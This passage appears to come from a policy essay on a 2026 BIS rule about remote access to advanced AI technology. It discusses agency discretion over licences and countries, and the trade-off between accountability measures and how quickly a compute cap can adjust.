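The November rule is a small example of how much discretion such a body might have. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides licences case by case, and the Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the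 government. Companies may struggle to find out who made a decision that affects them.

Published reasons, a right of appeal and fixed rules for exceptions would limit that power. They would also make the cap slower to adjust, a serious drawback if training methods are improving several-fold a year.
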